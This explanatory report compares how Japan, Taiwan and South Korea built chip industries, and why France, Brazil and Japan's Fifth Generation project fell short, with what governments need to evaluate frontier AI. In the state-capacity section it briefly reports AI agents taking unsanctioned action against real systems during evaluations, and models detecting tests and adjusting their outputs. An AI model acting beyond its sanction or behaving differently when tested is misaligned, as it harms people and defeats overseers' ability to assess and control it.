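# What made national technology strategies succeed, and the lessons for government capacity in AI safety

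## What is state capacity, and why compare chip policy with AI safety?

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets a country's goals and measures for AI, usually in areas such as research, skills, digital infrastructure and regulation. Finland developed one in 2017, and Japan, France, Germany and Britain followed in 2018, according to *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025). *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) surveys 74 national strategies and excludes another 11 because they were not in English. Thirty more were still in progress at the time.

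Far fewer governments can test one of the leading AI models themselves. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a group drawn largely from Beijing research institutions, examined public records from 24 countries. Fewer than 40 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for safety audits and for red-teaming, in which testers look for ways to make a system fail. That share probably overstates what governments can do themselves, because the assessment also counted the work of companies and universities. Sixteen countries had stable arrangements for writing and updating standards, but only seven had them for the organisation, money and practical ability needed to carry out decisions. Because the assessment relied on public records, it would have missed anything a government keeps secret.

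The history of semiconductors, the chips inside every computer, shows a similar gap. For decades governments have announced plans to build chip and computer industries. Some of those plans worked and many failed, and economists and political scientists have long studied why. Their findings bear on the newer question of what enables a state to evaluate advanced AI, oversee computing power and support safety research, rather than only announce plans to do so.

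### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3 among its examples from March 2025. Developers have since released much stronger models, so lawmakers need a more durable definition than a list. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. The European Union's AI Act defines a broader class, general-purpose AI, by the wide range of distinct tasks a model can perform competently. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets out both definitions.

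California's threshold is a quantity of compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. This power comes from specialised chips, installed by the thousand in data centres. Compute oversight is a government's ability to know who holds or uses large amounts of compute and to enforce rules about it, such as a requirement that companies report very large data centres.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. For example, a tester might give a model increasingly difficult hacking problems and record how many it solves. An AI safety institute is a government body that runs such tests and studies the risks of advanced AI, whatever its official name. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute, and America's is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

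Industrial policy is government action meant to change which industries or technologies a country has. The US CHIPS Act, for example, subsidises domestic chip factories. Subsidies are the most familiar tool, but *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024) also counts import protection, worker training and regular meetings in which officials and firms work through an industry's problems. With all of these tools, the government favours some activities over others.

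### State capacity and its five parts

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. For example, *A New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász and Lane, 2024) says that an export programme may need "a platoon of skilled administrators" and detailed data on what each firm sells abroad. A government without these can still pass a law creating the programme, but it may not be able to run it.

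*State Capacity as Power* (Lindvall and Teorell, 2016) defines state capacity as the strength of the causal link between the policies a government adopts and the outcomes it intends. If two governments adopt the same policy for the same purpose, the one with more capacity is more likely to succeed. Under this definition, capacity varies by policy area, so a state that collects taxes well may be unable to test a frontier model. Capacity also depends on what a government intends, so a country whose AI strategy aims only to put computers in schools has not failed if it tests no models.

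Nobody can observe a causal link directly, and inferring capacity from good outcomes makes "high-capacity states succeed" true by definition. Lindvall and Teorell therefore propose measuring the resources that strengthen the link, chiefly revenue, a skilled workforce and information. Williams, in *Beyond State Capacity*, prefers to study how bureaucracies actually perform rather than their hypothetical capacity. Resources are visible before the results come in, but a well-equipped agency may still do very little.

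A workable test for AI combines the two. Its five parts are the three resources (skilled staff, secure money and access to information), the legal authority to use them, and action on the findings.

Lindvall and Teorell's account of coercion helps to show why authority and information need separate entries. Suppose a government wants AI developers to submit models for testing before release. Writing u for the value a developer places on each outcome, the threat of a penalty works when

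u(submit) > u(refuse) − u(punishment).

Without a law, the last term is zero, and the developer submits only if it already prefers to, or if the government offers it a reward or persuades it. Even with a law, officials can punish refusal only if they have the information to tell which developers complied.

Staff are perhaps the hardest of the five to acquire quickly. Lindvall and Teorell stress that states build up a skilled workforce over years and cannot create one from scratch. Pay is a major obstacle at the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Its policy and legal officers earn a base salary of roughly $52,000 to $109,000, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), while leading AI companies offer about $199,000 to $290,000 for such roles in their European offices. Testing is also delicate. Schwab and colleagues report that Britain's institute recorded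 nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. The number of people in post who can design and supervise such a test, and how long they stay, are much better evidence of capacity here than the number of authorised positions.

Funding has to last long enough to keep those people. It also has to cover equipment, because testing a frontier model takes a great deal of compute. Britain's institute has priority access to national supercomputers. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that the AI Act, by contrast, gives no clear guidance on how the AI Office should get the compute it needs.

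A government can have access to information without legal authority. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that some companies have let Britain's institute test models before release, but they do so at their own discretion and can stop at any time. Regulators may also have strong powers but too few qualified staff to use them, as Tran (2026) observes in *Who Can Change Course?* Even a tester with full access may learn less than it hoped, because frontier models can detect tests with up to 80 percent accuracy and adjust their outputs. An evaluation can therefore show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it cannot prove that the model lacks one.

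Existing arrangements look weakest on the last part, action. Schwab and colleagues mapped AI rules in twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, and found that almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings. Only 22 percent of the provisions they recorded were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions placed a binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated. Tests change nothing unless someone can act on the results, but a regulator or minister could hold the enforcement powers instead of the testing body.

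The table gives examples of what would count as evidence for each part.

| | Evaluation | Compute oversight | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff | Engineers in post who design and run tests on frontier models | Specialists who can inspect data centres and interpret chip records | Researchers who stay in the field for years |
| Secure money | Several years of actual spending, plus guaranteed time on large computers | Paid inspectors and investigators | Grants that arrive on time and outlast one government |
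| Legal authority | Power to require a model for testing | Power to demand records and penalise false ones | Legal protection for researchers who probe commercial models |
| Access to information | Models before release, including versions without safeguards | Records of who buys, holds and rents large numbers of chips, with independent checks | Models, data and compute for researchers outside the companies |
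| Action on findings | A developer fixes a flaw or delays a release after a test | Officials block a prohibited sale or fine a firm | Testers or developers adopt a method that the funding produced |

Technical researchers sometimes use a finer list of capacities. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) summarises one taxonomy of six: assessment, access, verification, security, operationalisation and ecosystem monitoring. This taxonomy is a good inventory of technical work, whoever does it. The five-part test is narrower and is for judging whether a particular government can get that work done and use the results.

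### Working capacity and symbolic commitments

A symbolic commitment is a promise made without the money, staff, authority or information to carry it out, or one where nobody checks whether it is kept. People can easily mistake such promises for capacity because they often come with something tangible, such as a document or a new building.

A published plan is the most common case. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, tracks which countries have strategies, but warns that the data show policy intent, not actual progress. Most strategies are aspirational, with no detailed roadmap for implementation and no way to track it, according to *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. International scorecards can further blur the distinction between intent and progress. The World Internet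 Conference's assessors count having a national AI strategy as one indicator of institutional readiness, and institutions scored highest of their six dimensions. For indicators of implementation, however, they ask for records of enforcement, incident response or exercises, and do not accept a newly adopted rule instead.

Budget announcements need similar care because a total may cover ten years, repackage older money or include private investment that has yet to arrive. Audited spending is better evidence, and a record of what the money bought is better still. Hardware counts can mislead too. Stanford HAI counts 44 state-backed AI supercomputing clusters in Europe and Central Asia in 2025, up from 3 in 2018, but government testers may not have access to any of them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that many countries have only one-off projects in national compute, models or data,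 and that some of these are not operational.

New agencies are harder to judge, because even those that end up working well start as announcements. Tran's sensible rule of thumb is that an official announcement shows that a body has a mandate, but only an evaluation of its work shows that it operates. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2013) describes how governments copy the outward form of successful organisations elsewhere and thereby hide a persistent lack of function, which it calls isomorphic mimicry. The paper concerns development aid, but an AI safety institute could similarly have a director, a logo and a seat at international meetings, and no model to test. The paper also warns against placing unrealistic expectations on young organisations, which can stop them from learning. An institute with few results in its first year may just be too new to have produced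 more.

Suppose a government promises a national AI testing centre with a budget of $100 million. At the announcement, the government has shown none of the five parts. Two years later, an outsider could ask how many engineers work there, how much of the money the centre has spent, whether developers must cooperate, which models it has examined and what changed as a result. If nobody can find out, the promise counts as symbolic under the second half of the definition, even if the centre is doing some useful work.

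### Why semiconductors are a useful comparison

Chip policy is a useful comparison for AI safety partly because both fields change quickly. Chipmakers have moved to new manufacturing processes every few years for decades, so an official's technical knowledge soon goes out of date. Frontier AI models change even faster.

Juhász and colleagues explain two standard practical objections to industrial policy. The first is that officials know less than firms do, and rarely enough to pick the right targets. The second is political capture, in which lobbying turns public programmes to private benefit. An AI regulator faces a version of both problems. Companies know most directly how they train, test and release their models, and outsiders cannot easily tell from company statements alone whether the safeguards are in place. A regulator that relies on those companies for information may also come to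 share their views.

Cost also links the two fields. Tran describes advanced chips, data centres and large AI models as expensive, concentrated in a few places and exposed to geopolitical pressure. Private investment in AI far exceeds public funding, at least in the United States. Stanford HAI puts US private investment at $285.9 billion in 2025 alone, and public AI contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion in total from 2013 to 2024. No safety institute will outspend the companies it tests, so it has to choose carefully what to build itself.

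Security also matters in both fields. Relying less on foreign chips can make a whole country safer, a benefit that no single firm fully considers when choosing a supplier. With AI, the worry is partly about supply and partly about the models themselves, which may help users develop weapons or attack computer systems. High stakes can make governments willing to spend more, but can also lead them to adopt plans they cannot manage. *The Political Economy of Industrial Policy* (Juhász and Lane, 2024) argues that industrial policy is more likely to fail when it exceeds a state's governance capacity.

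Chip policy is also useful as evidence because chip programmes have had decades to succeed or fail, whereas the first AI safety institutes date only from late 2023.

Still, producing chips and overseeing AI are different tasks. A chip programme is supposed to help domestic firms grow, and sales partly show whether it is working. An overseer may have to slow a firm down, and its best result may be preventing an accident. Lessons about subsidies or export targets may therefore not transfer. Lessons about hiring engineers, keeping a budget through a change of government and getting facts out of reluctant companies are more likely to, because an AI safety institute has to do these things too.

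## How did Japan, South Korea and Taiwan build chip industries?

In 1980, three of the world's ten largest chip sellers were Japanese, and none was South Korean or Taiwanese. By 1990, Japan had five of the ten, including the top two. South Korea's Samsung ranked second in 2000 and Taiwan's TSMC ranked third in 2010, according to Bown and Wang's *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* (2024).

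Researchers often call these countries developmental states, meaning that a skilled bureaucracy steered firms toward new industries. That is broadly right, but the three governments did quite different things. Japan's government persuaded five rival companies to share a laboratory. Taiwan's government bought foreign technology and created companies to use it. South Korea's government built up large business groups, which later moved into advanced chips mostly on their own.

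### Japan's shared laboratory

In the 1950s, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) decided which firms could license foreign chip technology. The government forced changes that favoured the Japanese side in 40 percent of the cases firms submitted for approval, according to Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues' *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2024).

MITI was less successful at reorganising the industry. In 1971 it pushed six computer makers into three pairs to compete with IBM, then the dominant computer company, but the partners barely cooperated. MITI also lost some of its control over trade in 1974, when Japan fully opened its market to imported chips under American pressure, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan.

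That same spring, an anonymous document of 40 to 50 pages reached Japanese officials and computer executives. It described IBM's plan to use chips holding about a million bits in its next computers. According to 谷 (Tani)'s *超LSI国家プロジェクト*, a Japanese history of the project that followed, the plan had leaked from an antitrust case against IBM. Such chips required very large-scale integration (VLSI), or more than 100,000 components on a single chip.

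Accounts differ on who proposed a joint laboratory in response. Sakakibara (1983), in *From Imitation to Innovation*, credits the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, and says that MITI was sceptical and that the companies wanted subsidies they could spend as they chose. A history from the US National Academies credits MITI's electronics officials and the ministry's own researchers. Sakakibara's version deserves some weight because it draws on interviews with participants and press reports from 1975, but politicians and officials may both have contributed to the proposal.

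The VLSI project began in March 1976 and lasted four years. Its members were Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. Oki, the sixth computer maker, was in financial trouble and lost its place. The project spent about ¥70 billion ($288 million), of which ¥30 billion came from the government as interest-free loans. MITI's successor, METI, gives almost the same figures, ¥29 billion out of ¥73 billion. The National Academies put the government's share at 60 percent, which therefore looks too high.

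The rival companies argued for about half a year before agreeing on a site for the laboratory, and for about a year before agreeing on research topics. Yasuo Tarui, an engineer from MITI's own laboratory, ran the research. He picked about 100 researchers by name and asked the companies to lend them. Tarui limited the work to basic problems that all five companies shared, such as drawing finer circuit patterns, and left out anything close to product design, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*.

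Masato Nebashi, a retired MITI official, handled most of the other problems. He described his method as "to drink with them as frequently as I could". More formally, each of the six research teams mixed people from different companies, and the home companies continued to assess their own staff so that nobody felt cut off from a career there.

The project built three kinds of machine that use electron beams to draw circuit lines a micrometre wide or less. It produced more than 1,000 patent applications, 16 percent of which named inventors from different companies. About fifty suppliers, including Canon, helped make experimental equipment. The foreign share of Japan's market for chipmaking equipment fell from 70–80 percent in the project's first years to about 50 percent in 1980.

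METI also links the project to the rise in Japan's share of the world chip market, from 28 percent in 1975 to 52 percent in 1988. The rise is weak evidence of the project's effect, because nobody knows how the same companies would have done without it. The companies did most of the research in their own laboratories, and METI estimates that subsidies to them were worth at most 0.3 to 0.5 percent of their sales. Kim (1997), in *The Evolution of Governance and the Growth Dynamics of the Korean Semiconductor Industry*, sees no clear evidence that the project was unequivocally successful or cooperative. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that the project helped competitors solve some common manufacturing problems, probably sooner than they would have separately.

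### Taiwan's public institute

In the mid-1970s Taiwan had factories that packaged foreign chips, but no industry that made its own. Pan Wen-yuan, a Chinese-American engineer who had worked at the American electronics company RCA, proposed buying the technology abroad. The government committed to this after the economics minister, Sun Yun-suan, hosted a breakfast meeting in a Taipei noodle restaurant, as Huang recounts in *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (2024).

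The job went to the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a public body that Sun had founded in 1973. Pan assembled a group of Chinese-American engineers to advise it. They chose a modest product, chips for electronic watches, and a low-power technology that suited it. ITRI built a demonstration factory despite objections from some Taiwanese officials and overseas engineers that a public institute should not make and sell products.

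Taiwan sent proposals to 14 American companies and chose RCA, which offered the best terms and charged a licence fee of $3.5 million, according to the trade publication DIGITIMES. ITRI signed the agreement on 5 March 1976 and sent 19 engineers to RCA in April, Taiwan Today reports. More than 30 eventually went. They learned every step, from circuit design to testing and packaging. RCA's technology was no longer the newest, but it gave them a complete process to practise on.

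By the end of 1977 the demonstration factory was making chips. Its yield, the share of chips that work, reached 70 percent, compared with 50 percent at RCA's own factories, according to Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan’s Chip Dominance*. In 1980 ITRI moved part of the team and its technology into a new company, United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), with public and private investors. AmCham Taiwan's *Inside Taiwan’s First Semiconductor Company* (2025) describes UMC as the first, although foreign-owned packaging plants were already operating in Taiwan.

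Taiwan soon had small companies that designed chips but could not afford factories. Three of them asked the government for money around 1985. The government consulted ITRI, whose new president, Morris Chang, had spent about 25 years at Texas Instruments. Chang and ITRI advised against investing in the companies directly and proposed a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies to sell.

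Chang invited more than a dozen chip companies to invest in Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), and only Philips, the Dutch electronics company, agreed. Philips first wanted half of TSMC in return for its technology. ITRI showed that its engineers had already mastered some of that technology, and Philips settled for 27.5 percent, paid in cash. Without engineers of its own, the government would have had a much weaker bargaining position. It provided $100 million, and TSMC opened in 1987.

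By 1988, ITRI had lost most of the factory's remaining staff to private companies. This did not worry its managers, who saw supplying the industry with people as part of their job.

### South Korea's business groups

South Korea's military government took control of the banks in the early 1960s. From 1973 it used them to push companies into steel, ships, chemicals and other heavy industries. Favoured firms received loans at interest rates below inflation, on condition that they exported almost from the start. Much of the benefit went to the chaebol, large conglomerates such as Samsung and Hyundai. By the early 1980s the ten largest chaebol accounted for a fifth of the country's industrial production.

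Chips were a low priority in this programme. In 1974 a private joint venture opened South Korea's first plant for making chips rather than just assembling them. Kim reports that the venture had no noticeable state help. Samsung later bought it. In February 1983 Lee Byung-chul, the head of Samsung, decided to invest heavily in DRAM, the chips used for a computer's working memory. Samsung licensed designs from the American company Micron and set up an office in Silicon Valley. By November it had developed a DRAM chip that held about 64,000 bits. The trade ministry had planned for domestic production of much simpler consumer-electronics chips only from the mid-1980s at the earliest.

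The timing was bad, because the price of these memory chips fell from about $3 in mid-1984 to $0.30 a year later. Samsung had lost roughly $250 million on chips by the end of 1986, but profits from the group's other businesses kept the chip division going. Then a trade agreement between the United States and Japan led Japanese companies to cut production. Prices rose from late 1987, and within a year Samsung recovered everything it had invested in chips over the previous five years.

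The joint research programme came after Samsung's first successes. The companies proposed it in October 1985, according to *The Case Study on Joint R&D of 4M DRAM Technology in Korea* (Joo, 2019). It became more urgent in January 1986, when Texas Instruments sued Samsung and several Japanese companies over patents. The Japanese companies were able to settle because they had patents of their own to trade, but Samsung had none to trade and suffered heavy losses.

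South Korea's programme ran from October 1986 to March 1989 and aimed to develop a four-million-bit memory chip, the 4M DRAM. According to Kim, the government contributed about $50 million and the companies about $47 million. A public laboratory, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), managed the work. The companies were originally supposed to cooperate on the Japanese model, but Samsung was well ahead of Hyundai and Goldstar (now LG) and refused to share what it knew, so each company worked in its own laboratory.

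The organisers used this rivalry by giving each company its own targets and scoring every stage of its work, according to ETRI's *Jump to becoming*. Successful companies received more subsidised credit, while those that missed their targets lost funding for later projects. The committee that judged each company included people from the other two, so Hyundai and Goldstar could learn from Samsung's progress even though Samsung would not work with them.

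A prototype was ready in February 1988, earlier than planned. Kim concludes that Samsung could have developed the chip alone, but that the programme helped it do so faster and narrowed its gap with the market leaders to six months. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Samsung became the world's largest producer of memory chips in 1993.

### Four explanations

The political scientist Chalmers Johnson based his explanation on Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982) describes it as a pilot agency, the one ministry that coordinates a country's industrial policy. Such a ministry recruits the best graduates, and politicians give its officials room to make policy. It controls things companies need, such as foreign licences and credit, so they have good reason to follow its advice even where no law requires it. Officials use that influence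 to move companies into new industries, then let them compete there.

MITI's control over licences in the 1950s fits this account well. The VLSI project fits it less well, especially if Sakakibara is right that politicians overcame MITI's doubts. South Korea's memory programme fits it least well. The trade ministry wanted the companies' association to run the programme, the science ministry wanted ETRI in charge, and four ministries needed several rounds of talks to settle the matter. A single coordinating ministry may save time, but South Korea ran this programme without one.

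Alice Amsden's *Asia's Next Giant* (1989) attributes South Korea's growth to the conditions the state attached to its help. Cheap loans alone might just make a company's owners richer. But a company that has to export to keep its loans must improve its products and cut its costs, because foreign customers have no reason to do it favours. Exports also give officials a figure they can check without knowing much about the technology.

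Kim's account of the heavy-industry loans supports this mechanism, but the loans relate less directly to chips because they mainly built up the groups that later paid for chip factories. The 4M DRAM programme is a closer match, since funding depended on technical results, though officials needed experts to judge them. Japan's VLSI project had no comparable export condition. Its loans came with detailed paperwork, including quarterly spending statements, which shows where money went but is much weaker evidence of whether anyone learned anything.

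In *Governing the Market* (1990), Robert Wade developed his theory of the governed market mainly from Taiwan's experience. In this theory, the government raises total investment and directs more of it to certain industries than private investors would. It also exposes these industries to foreign competition, at least in export markets. Wade distinguished between leading the market, where the government backs something companies would not have tried, and following it, where the government supports plans companies already have.

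The government clearly led the market in the RCA transfer. It was the only sponsor, and ITRI had trained engineers and a working factory before private investors put money into UMC. TSMC is nearly as good an example of the government leading, because many companies turned Chang down. The 4M DRAM programme, in contrast, followed the market.

To lead, a government needs officials who can judge a technology. Eleven of Taiwan's first fourteen economics ministers had degrees in engineering or science, according to Wade's figures in the National Academies' *Taiwan’s Industrial Technology Research Institute*. Taiwan's one-party government also protected its officials from political pressure. But a similar system of expert advisers led Taiwan to make biotechnology a priority in 1982, and thirty years later the results were modest. Good advisers improve the odds of success, but they were less reliable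 than Taiwan's record in chips alone suggests.

In *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), the sociologist Peter Evans argued that officials can work closely with companies without serving them if they are both autonomous and embedded. Officials are autonomous when they win their jobs on merit and have careers worth protecting, an idea he later tested statistically with James Rauch. Without this autonomy, well-connected officials end up handing out favours. Officials are embedded when they deal with companies constantly and so learn what those companies can do. Without these contacts, even autonomous officials make plans that nobody can carry out.

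Evans's own example from South Korea, retold by Goldberg and colleagues, is the digital telephone exchange. Developing one was too risky for private firms. The communications ministry, which controlled the country's telephone purchases, persuaded foreign suppliers such as Ericsson to share some technology and train ETRI's staff. ETRI then designed an exchange suited to countries with large rural populations. Korean companies took part in the research and manufactured the product from the beginning. ITRI is another good example, because it had overseas advisers and its staff moved steadily into industry.

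Close contact does not guarantee honest information, though, because companies may flatter officials whose goodwill they need. By the mid-1990s the Korean companies were gaining little from the government's later memory projects, but they kept taking part because they feared losing future favours to their rivals. One official suspected this and told Kim that the companies were "reluctant to say so".

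### Rival explanations

Perhaps the companies deserve most of the credit. The best evidence is Samsung's decision in 1983, since the company moved ahead of official plans and got no meaningful direct help through its worst years. The Korean consortia also had an estimated budget of only $360 million for 1986 to 1993, while Samsung alone planned to invest $1.3 billion in chip production in a single year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A New Force in Chip Wars*.

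Goldberg and colleagues give the state a larger role. They cite figures indicating that the South Korean government paid for most of the country's chip research through the 1980s. These figures are hard to reconcile with Kim's account, although public research money may have done little for the particular products that made Samsung successful. The state's earlier loans are stronger evidence of its role, because they helped Samsung grow large enough to survive its losses. Private initiative explains much less in Taiwan, where the government had to create the first chip company.

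Japan is the clearest case of companies succeeding against official advice. MITI wanted the country's six computer makers to combine in 1971, and they resisted. Five of the six later joined the VLSI project as separate competitors, and all five were among the world's ten largest chip sellers in 1990. MITI was probably wrong to think Japan had too many computer makers.

All three countries needed American technology. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had developed a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Even Japan's VLSI project, which aimed to catch up with IBM, spent an estimated quarter to a third of its money on American equipment. American customers mattered too, and in 1988 about 70 percent of South Korea's chip output went abroad under contracts to make chips for foreign brands. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were all Cold War allies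 of the United States, which made access easier. China used many of the same policies with less access and has not caught up in the same way. But access was not enough by itself, and RCA's licence would have been worth little to Taiwan without the engineers who learned to use the technology.

Cheap and patient capital also explains a good deal. Japanese chipmakers belonged to business groups with close ties to large banks, so they could keep investing during slumps when American companies cut back. This is valuable if costs fall with experience. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow studied memory chips from 1974 to 1992 and found that the cost of making one fell by 20 percent each time total past output doubled, as Bown and Wang report. After n doublings, the cost is

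cₙ = c₀ × 0.8ⁿ,

where c₀ is the starting cost. Ten doublings would bring it down to about 11 percent of where it began, so a company that keeps producing through a slump can come out of it with a large advantage. (Goldberg and colleagues find weaker learning effects in data from 2004 to 2014.)

Still, firms could not buy competence directly. Hyundai had plenty of capital but no experience in electronics. It started with the wrong kind of memory chip, and when it switched to DRAM, fewer than 30 percent of the units of one important product worked. It became profitable only in 1988, after learning the process by making chips to order for Texas Instruments.

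Authoritarian governments may also have helped by keeping labour cheap and obedient, but this seems to explain only part of the industry's growth. South Korea and Taiwan both restricted unions for most of this period, and low wages helped attract foreign assembly plants. But from 1973 companies were moving this work out of South Korea to lower-wage countries, and making memory chips depends much more on expensive machines and skilled engineers. Japan was also a democracy with legal unions. Authoritarian rule may have mattered more by protecting economic officials from parties and voters, though that is difficult to separate from the bureaucratic autonomy that Evans and Wade emphasise.

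Luck helped Samsung. South Korea did not negotiate the agreement that limited Japanese supply, and without that agreement Samsung might have kept losing money for much longer. But Samsung and Hyundai could profit from the shortage only because they had kept building factories through the crash, while most American companies had left the DRAM market.

### What the cases share and where they differ

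In all three countries, engineers started with foreign technology and learned by making chips or working on the equipment. Each programme also had a checkable technical goal: circuit lines of a micrometre, a watch chip that worked, or a 4M DRAM by a certain date. Funding commitments lasted several years. ITRI's national projects, for instance, ran on four-year contracts. People with technical training helped choose the goals, and companies eventually had to sell their chips to customers who could buy elsewhere.

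Governments also became less important as the companies grew. Goldberg and colleagues quote a description of Taiwan's government as changing from "father to friend". These common features may help explain why the three countries succeeded, but people study these countries because of their success, and some of the features may be just as common in countries that failed.

The table sets out the main differences.

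| | Japan | Taiwan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the first move | Politicians or officials, in response to IBM (1975–76) | Ministers and overseas engineers (mid-1970s) | Samsung (1983) |
| Who learned the technology | Five established companies | ITRI, then the companies it created | Three large business groups |
| Who paid at first | The companies, with repayable state loans | Almost entirely the state | The business groups, which earlier state loans had helped to build |
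| How knowledge spread | A shared laboratory | Engineers moving from ITRI to companies | Rivals on evaluation committees |
| Main product | Memory chips | Watch chips, then chips made to order | Memory chips |

Much of this variation follows from what each country already had. Japan had capable companies that did not trust each other, so officials worked to get them to cooperate. Taiwan's firms were mostly small and none could take on the risk, so its government had to develop the skills itself. South Korea's business groups were large enough to act first, and by 1986 the state was mostly helping them go faster.

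## Why did similar chip and computer programmes fail elsewhere?

In 1982 MITI, the ministry that had brought Japan's chipmakers into a shared laboratory, started another joint project to build computers that could reason. Ten years later the project had delivered none of the products MITI had promised. France, Brazil, China and the European Union have also missed major goals for chips or computers, often using policies similar to those that worked in East Asia.

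How badly each programme failed depends on the measure used. A programme can miss its own target but leave a viable industry, or leave no industry but train people who do good work elsewhere. It can also keep companies in business only because their customers overpay. Of the five cases, Brazil's comes closest to failing by every measure.

### France's national computer company

In 1964 the American company General Electric took control of Machines Bull, France's largest computer maker. American officials also held up the sale of a powerful computer to the French nuclear weapons programme. Charles de Gaulle's government responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, which aimed to create an independent French maker of medium and large computers.

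Its main instrument was a new company, CII, which private electrical groups formed from their computer businesses at the government's urging. The state gave CII research contracts and loans worth several hundred million francs over the first five years, and steered public bodies towards its machines. CII started with an American design under licence and later produced its own. Private customers mostly stayed with IBM and other American suppliers, so CII relied on the state for orders as well as money. In 1973 it joined Siemens of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands in a European venture. Two years later a new French government pulled out and merged CII with Honeywell-Bull, which was partly American-owned, even though the plan had aimed to avoid dependence on American companies.

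CII most likely failed because it competed with IBM across a wide range of machines while selling mainly to customers under pressure to buy French. Those orders kept the company going but gave officials little idea of whether its computers were any good. CII's shareholders were also rivals who disagreed about strategy.

The plan did better at research. It created a public computing institute, now called Inria, which is still one of Europe's main centres for computer science. In the 1970s Louis Pouzin's team there built an experimental network, Cyclades, whose method of sending data influenced the designers of the internet.

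### Brazil's protected market

In June 1977 Brazil's military government refused to let IBM, Burroughs, NCR and other foreign companies make minicomputers in the country. It relied instead on five small, new Brazilian firms, as Evans (1986) recounts. The policy, which aimed at technological autonomy, soon covered microcomputers too. In 1984 Congress passed an informatics law that gave this "market reserve" a legal basis for eight years, according to Jeff Seward's history of the policy.

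Brazil relied mainly on protection, so most of the cost fell on computer buyers rather than the government's budget. Luzio and Greenstein (1993), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, estimated that cost from newspaper price lists covering 513 Brazilian models. They worked out how much each feature, such as memory or a hard disk, added to the price, then compared prices for the same machine in Brazil and the United States. In 1984 the Brazilian version cost 87 percent more. They summarise the gap as 70 to 100 percent, but that looks too high for later years, since their annual figures show it narrowing to 27 percent by 1988. But Brazilian buyers remained years behind. In 1985 they got about the same value for money as American buyers had in mid-1981, and by 1990 the lag was more than five years.

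Their estimate of what buyers lost each year works out as

loss = k × S × (1 + ke/2),

where S is spending on legal Brazilian microcomputers, k is the proportion by which American prices were lower, and e, which they set at 1.5, is how strongly purchases respond to price. The first part, k × S, is the money buyers would have saved on the computers they bought anyway. The rest is the value of the extra computers they would have bought at lower prices. In 1986, with S at $746 million and k at 0.303, the loss was about $277 million. From 1984 to 1988 it came to $716 million, a third of everything buyers spent. Some of that money went to Brazilian producers, so the country as a whole lost less. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out the harm to industries that needed better computers.

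Brazil also protected component suppliers by requiring computer makers to use Brazilian parts, which cost two to five times world prices. The policy did not reward original work either. Seward describes a microcomputer industry that made almost nothing but IBM clones, in which companies doing serious research were at a disadvantage against those willing to copy designs or smuggle parts. By one estimate, smuggled machines made up 65 percent of the PC market by 1991. Large companies and public bodies were easy targets for raids, so they could not buy smuggled machines and became the domestic industry's main customers. The Brazilian firms did not produce for export.

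Fernando Collor promised during his 1989 presidential campaign to phase out protection, and he took office in March 1990. Quality-adjusted dollar prices had been falling by less than 5 percent a quarter, but then fell by about 15 percent a quarter. This suggests the firms could have done better earlier, but the official exchange rate exaggerates the change. In inflation-adjusted local currency, the decline sped up only from 6.6 to 9.4 percent a quarter.

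Luzio's *The Brazilian Microcomputer Industry* (1993) attributes the failure of Brazil's industry to ineffective policy combined with the technical complexity of some components. Beck's *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990* is more favourable, crediting Brazil with limiting the influence of multinationals for more than a decade, but it finds that the gains did not last. Brazil also struggled to keep its engineering skills, as many engineers lost their jobs and those who stayed eventually became sales representatives for joint ventures with foreign companies.

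### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to 1992 and looked a lot like the VLSI project. MITI again set up a central laboratory and borrowed researchers from rival companies. The director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, came from the same government laboratory as Yasuo Tarui, who had run the VLSI research. The government spent more than ¥50 billion (about $400 million), compared with ¥30 billion on VLSI, but over a much longer period.

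MITI had the far more ambitious goal of building computers that could draw conclusions from stored knowledge, understand speech and translate between languages. Fuchi's team pursued all of this through one method, logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Ordinary computers ran such programs slowly, so the team designed special machines with many processors working in parallel.

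By 1992 the laboratory had prototypes with hundreds of processors, and they were fast at logical inference. But cheap general-purpose computers had improved so quickly that few companies had reason to buy specialised ones. AI research was also moving away from hand-coded rules and towards systems that learn from data. MITI offered the project's software free to anyone, but no new computer industry followed.

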